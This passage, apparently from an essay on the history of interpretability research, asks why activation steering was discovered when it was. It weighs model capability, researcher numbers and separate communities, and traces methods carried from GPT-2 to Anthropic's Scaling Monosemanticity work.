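Improving only the models shortens the wait from ten years to four, and increasing only the number of people shortens it to one year. With both changes, several groups should succeed within a year or so of each other, much as happened in 2023. Separate communities lower q because people can't try an idea they have never heard of. A belief that networks aren't linear inside also lowers q.

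These factors are hard to separate because one can cause another. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many researchers moved into language research after the breakthroughs of GPT-3 and similar models. GPT-3 was closed, so outsiders couldn't experiment on its activations, but some of these new researchers could have tried steering on GPT-2, which was already available. If one of them discovered steering that way, a more capable model was necessary for the discovery, but only because it attracted the person who made it.

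People also carried methods from open models to closed ones. Monte MacDiarmid wrote code and ran experiments for the GPT-2 XL project, later joined Anthropic, and co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which studied Claude 3 Sonnet and came out a year after the GPT-2 XL post. His experience with a small, old model, gained outside Anthropic, helped qualify him to work on the company's large one.
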